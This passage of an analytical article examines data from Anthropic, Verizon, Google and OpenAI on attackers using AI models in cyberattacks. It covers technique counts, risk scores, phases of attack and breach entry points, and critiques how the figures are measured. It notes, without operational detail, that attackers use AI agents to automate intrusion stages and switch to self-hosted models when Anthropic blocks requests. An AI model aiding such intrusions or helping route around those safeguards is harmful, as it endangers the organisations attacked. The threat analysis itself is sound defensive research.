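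But almost all of the rise came from accounts moving from low to medium. In the 11 months of data that Verizon used, fewer than 1% of 793 accounts had a high or critical rating. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. An investigator who sees more of an attacker's activity has more evidence of intent and consequences, and can give the same behaviour more points.

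Individual techniques changed less. Between the two halves, the use of AI for account discovery (finding which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6% and capability development by 12%. The study reports these changes in percent, not percentage points. If attackers used AI for account discovery 200 times in the first half, an 8.9% increase would mean about 218 times in the second. A rise of 8.9 percentage points from 20% of accounts to 28.9% would be an increase of almost half.

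Guru and colleagues describe the 8.9% as an increase in "occurrences" but do not give the numbers behind it. If the second half contained 10% more accounts than the first, account discovery would have become slightly less common per account.

Anthropic's summary presents these figures as a shift from getting into networks to working inside them. The longer analysis, however, calls the shift "subtle" and says the most common techniques and their frequency did not change much. It does report that more attackers with low or medium skill used AI for live operations in the second half. That increase would matter more than an 8.9% change in one technique, because live operations used to require expertise.

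### Whether the number of techniques still shows danger

Security teams have often judged how dangerous attackers are by how many techniques they use. Guru and colleagues argue that AI has made this a poor guide. The median account used AI for 16 techniques, which they think might have indicated a well-resourced group five years ago. According to Anthropic's summary, the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The GTG-1002 espionage group used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

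Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. An attacker's technical skill was part of the risk score, so the researchers removed it before measuring its correlation with the rest of the score, which was only slightly higher at 0.28.

This supports a narrow version of the argument, that the number of techniques someone uses AI for is a poor predictor of Anthropic's score. The broader version has several problems.

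The study counts only the techniques attackers used Claude for. An expert who needs help with one exploit and does everything else by hand would count as using one technique, however many the whole attack involved. Security teams traditionally counted the techniques they saw in the attack itself, and the study did not test that measure.

The study also included only accounts with enough misuse to get banned and enough activity to leave a detailed record. Leaving out the mildest cases usually weakens a correlation, much as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. The study has no comparable data from before attackers used AI, so it cannot show that the relationship used to be stronger.

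The score also doesn't measure damage. GTG-1002 scored 100 partly because Anthropic investigated the campaign in depth and found its consequences. An attacker investigated less thoroughly could have done similar harm and scored lower. A better test would compare the number of techniques with what victims lost.

Which techniques an attacker uses seems more informative than how many. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues expect even this signal to fade as more attackers use AI inside networks. They think the lasting difference will be how well the scaffold lets a model carry out one stage after another. The way GTG-1002 worked makes this plausible, but that one group is their main evidence.

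They also point out that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent directing a whole attack, so even a perfect count of techniques would miss that behavior. All 13,873 observations fitted existing categories because the researchers had used those categories to record them.

### Google's 12,000 attempts

Google's threat intelligence staff catalogued a larger collection of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Rodriguez and colleagues used to choose their typical attacks. Their paper describes the source as the use of Gemini by known APT groups from more than 20 countries, whereas Anthropic's accounts include attackers of all kinds.

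The paper sorts about thirty examples by phase, combining delivery and exploitation. For reconnaissance, attackers researched known vulnerabilities and the staff of target organisations. For weaponization, they asked for help adding encryption to existing malicious code. For delivery and exploitation, they wanted more persuasive fraudulent business emails. For actions on objectives, they wanted help finding sensitive documents in large collections.

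The paper does not state how many of the 12,000 attempts belonged to each phase. It lists seven examples for reconnaissance and three for the last phase, but those numbers only reflect what the researchers chose to print. The sorting is also loose in places, since brainstorming a publicity campaign appears under weaponization and analysing security software appears under two headings. Most of the examples are questions or requests for code, so AI assisted with the work and a person carried it out.

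In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that relies on AI and changes its behaviour while it runs. In February 2026, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI was making attackers more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. For government-backed groups, reconnaissance and social engineering stood out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

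By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing the use of AI as "industrial-scale". *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises the group's September findings, which include agents that automate stages of an attack and collect credentials with less human direction. In November, the group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous agents. These statements are consistent with the intrusions that Anthropic and Unit 42 investigated in 2026, but they describe a trend and cannot be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

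Google's reports also emphasise research on targets, while Anthropic's emphasise writing malicious software. Differences between the companies' products may explain much of this. Eighty per cent of the attackers in Anthropic's study used Claude Code, a programming tool, so it is unsurprising that most of them were programming. If attackers mainly used a company's search assistant, that company would probably find that AI was most popular for reconnaissance.

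### AI use compared with actual breaches

Verizon also had records of more than 22,000 data breaches, so it could compare what attackers asked AI for with how they got into organisations. It found 837 uses of AI for initial access in Anthropic's data, of which 44% were for phishing and 32% for exploiting software flaws. In the breaches, attackers got in through phishing 16% of the time and by exploiting software flaws 31% of the time.

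Phishing's share of breaches had barely moved in several years, although attackers were clearly using AI to write emails. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful. That would fit the trial by Heiding and colleagues, in which AI-written emails did no better than those of human experts. But phishing's share would also stay the same if AI helped attackers equally with every method of breaking in, even though the number of successful phishing attacks would rise. Verizon also notes that its data leave out fraud against private individuals, where AI-written messages may work better.

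Exploitation became more common, rising from 20% of breaches to 31% in a year. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the study, links this to AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The full study offers another explanation, that organisations left more known flaws unfixed, which would have given attackers more ways in even without AI. The median organisation had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of those under attack, up from 11, and organisations completely fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%.

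The timing also limits the comparison. The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, and the Anthropic data run from March 2025 to February 2026. The two periods overlap by only eight months, and both end before the release of Mythos Preview and later models.

Verizon also checked whether AI was helping attackers with unusual techniques. For the median observation, MITRE already listed 55 malicious programs or tools that used the same technique. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Attackers were mostly using AI for familiar techniques, which defenders already know how to detect. But this check could not have found a completely new technique, because the data contain only those that ATT&CK lists.

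### Attackers who use several models

OpenAI's misuse reports consist mainly of case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says OpenAI had reported on and disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. That figure includes scams and political influence campaigns, so it is not a count of computer intrusions. The contents page of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists eight cases, including three about scams and four about covert influence operations. OpenAI's general finding in October 2025 was that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, which agrees with Verizon's result on familiar techniques.

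OpenAI's most useful evidence for interpreting the counts is that, in 2025, it increasingly found attackers using more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Suppose the group that attacked Marta's firm researched her with Gemini, wrote the hidden program with Claude and explored the network with a downloaded model on its own computer. Google would record reconnaissance, Anthropic would record weaponization, and nobody would record the network exploration. Adding the companies' figures would also count the group twice.

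Attackers' use of models they run themselves may also distort the trends. Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests to develop ransomware. If attackers respond by writing their ransomware with a downloadable model, Anthropic will see less of it even though the attackers have not stopped. A fall in observed misuse in one phase can therefore mean that a safeguard works, that attackers have switched to other models, or both.

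### Common uses and automated phases

Many attackers can use AI in a phase without fully automating it. Someone who writes a malicious program with Claude's help may still design it, test it and decide when to use it. The 67.3% includes these people along with any whose agents did all the work.

The number of observations does not measure how much work attackers did. Anthropic's 13,873 observations average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques. Anthropic therefore seems to have counted each technique about once per account, however often the attacker used it. Someone who asks a single question about lateral movement could add as much to the total as someone whose agent spends all night moving through a company's network.
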